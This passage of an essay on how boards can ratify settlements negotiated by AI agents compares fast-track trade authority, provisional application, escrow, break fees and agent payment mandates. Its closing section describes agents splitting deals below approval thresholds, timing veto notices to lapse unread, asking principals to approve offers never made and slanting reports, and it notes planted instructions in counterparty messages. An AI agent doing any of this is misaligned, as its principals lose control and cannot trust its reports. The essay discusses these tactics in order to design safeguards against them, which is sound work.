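Third Way's *Trade Promotion Authority* replies that Congress keeps its ultimate authority and can use the procedure to set specific objectives for the negotiators. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, in *Fast track authority and international trade negotiations*, treat the decision to grant fast track as a choice between having the president or the majority in Congress represent the country. In their model, legislators' stakes in exporting and import-competing industries affect whether they give up the power to amend, and they find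 strong support for this in congressional votes on fast track since 1974. But even if a majority gave up amendments in its own interest, the minority lost a way to change agreements it disliked.

The critics are right that Congress lost control over details. The Senate Finance Committee unanimously backed an amendment to the bill for the Oman agreement, but the Bush administration left it out and the bill still passed.

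However, Congress can take fast track away. The House refused to renew it in 1998 by 243 votes to 180, and it lapsed from 1994 to 2002, from 2007 to 2015, and again in July 2021. Fast track also gives Congress more control than the veto window the House had first proposed, because no agreement that changes American law takes effect until both chambers vote for it. A board that adopted a similar procedure would lose less control if it could meaningfully influence the terms before its agent accepted them.

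### Performing a deal before ratification

Under article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty says so or they agree in some other way. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can stop applying it by notifying the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

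A state that provisionally applies a treaty and then refuses to ratify it may still be bound by obligations from the provisional period. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal held that Russia was bound anyway because it had applied the treaty provisionally, and ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia spent years challenging the award in Dutch courts.

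Firms can get some of the same benefits through *escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds money until both sides meet agreed conditions. When the agents agree, B pays the $5 million to the escrow holder and A pauses its lawsuit. The holder pays A if both boards approve and returns the money to B if either refuses. A then knows the cash exists, and both firms save legal fees while they wait.

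B could also stop selling the disputed product during the review, which would remove its incentive to stall. In the earlier example, B would give up $600,000 of earnings over three months, and A's board might still refuse the deal. To cover that risk, A could promise B a *break fee*, a fixed payment if A's board rejects the deal.

But a break fee of $600,000 would weaken the board's veto, because a trial would then leave A with $3.4 million instead of $4 million. If someone had tricked A's agent into accepting $3.5 million, the board would do better to approve that bad deal than to reject it, pay the fee and go to trial. A smaller fee would distort the vote less but also give B less protection.

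The boards would have to authorise provisional steps like these separately, before the talks, because an agent that can only propose terms cannot bind A to pause its lawsuit or pay a break fee.

### How payment systems record approval

Payment companies have begun to record users' consent to purchases by AI agents. According to the law firm Goodwin Procter, Visa requires companies that provide such payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. The firm's lawyers advise that the record show what the user reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. They don't consider a ticked box or a voice prompt enough.

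The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, uses signed digital documents that it also calls mandates. A shopper who is present signs the exact basket and price. A shopper who will be away signs an instruction in advance, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy when an offer fits the instruction. The signatures let a merchant or bank check later what the shopper approved.

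A deal can satisfy every recorded limit and still be bad. Goodwin Procter gives the example of an agent that books a flight that matches all of the user's instructions but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. A mandate to accept $4.8 million or more would allow a settlement of $4.9 million paid in equal yearly instalments over 20 years. At 6% interest, those payments are worth only about $2.8 million today.

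These systems record one buyer's consent to a payment. For them to record ratification of a settlement, both boards would have to sign the same full text, and the software would have to withhold payment until it had both signatures.

### Getting around the rules

Negotiators can avoid an approval threshold by splitting a deal. Suppose a company's agent needs approval for settlements above $10,000 and has a $48,000 dispute over five deliveries. It could make five settlements of $9,600, and no person would review any of them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because an agent trained to close deals quickly might learn that small ones go through faster.

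The usual remedy for splitting deals to avoid approval is to add related deals together. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and combine a customer's transactions on the same day. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime. A company could likewise count all settlements with one counterparty in a quarter as a single deal. It would also have to track terms other than money, since ten small contracts could together give the counterparty exclusive rights in every region.

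A veto window can expire before anyone reads the notice. An agent could send a 48-hour notice on the Friday evening before a holiday, or among 300 routine ones. Fast track avoids the holiday problem by counting only days when Congress is in session, and a company could count only working days. The company could also start the clock when a named person opens the notice, and limit how many notices that person has open at once. But that person could then block a deal by never opening the notice, so an unopened notice should go to someone else after a few days.

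Agents can also influence a ratifier's decision through what they report. Liu found that agents sometimes asked their principals to approve an amount the other side had not offered. This happened in up to 27% of episodes with one model and at most 7% with the others. An agent can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by showing A's board three similar cases that settled for less and leaving out two that settled for more.

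An independent summary would help with this, written by a lawyer or a second AI system, preferably from another developer, using the record of the talks rather than the agent's report. It should give the exact terms, the best offer that A's agent turned down, and what is likely to happen if the board refuses. A second AI system could still make some of the same mistakes as A's agent, and it would also read the other side's messages, which might contain planted instructions.

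Ratifiers can also have access to the full record. Access alone did not stop agents misleading their users in Pan and colleagues' tests, so it may help only if someone checks the record. Suppose an agent misleads its user in 14% of deals, about the average rate in those tests. An auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen records has a 95% chance of finding at least one such case, provided they recognise it. If the agent does so in 1.6% of deals, the auditor would need to read about 186 records for the same chance. Reading that many is feasible for a company that settles 2,000 disputes a day, but a board that votes on one settlement a year should have someone read its full record.
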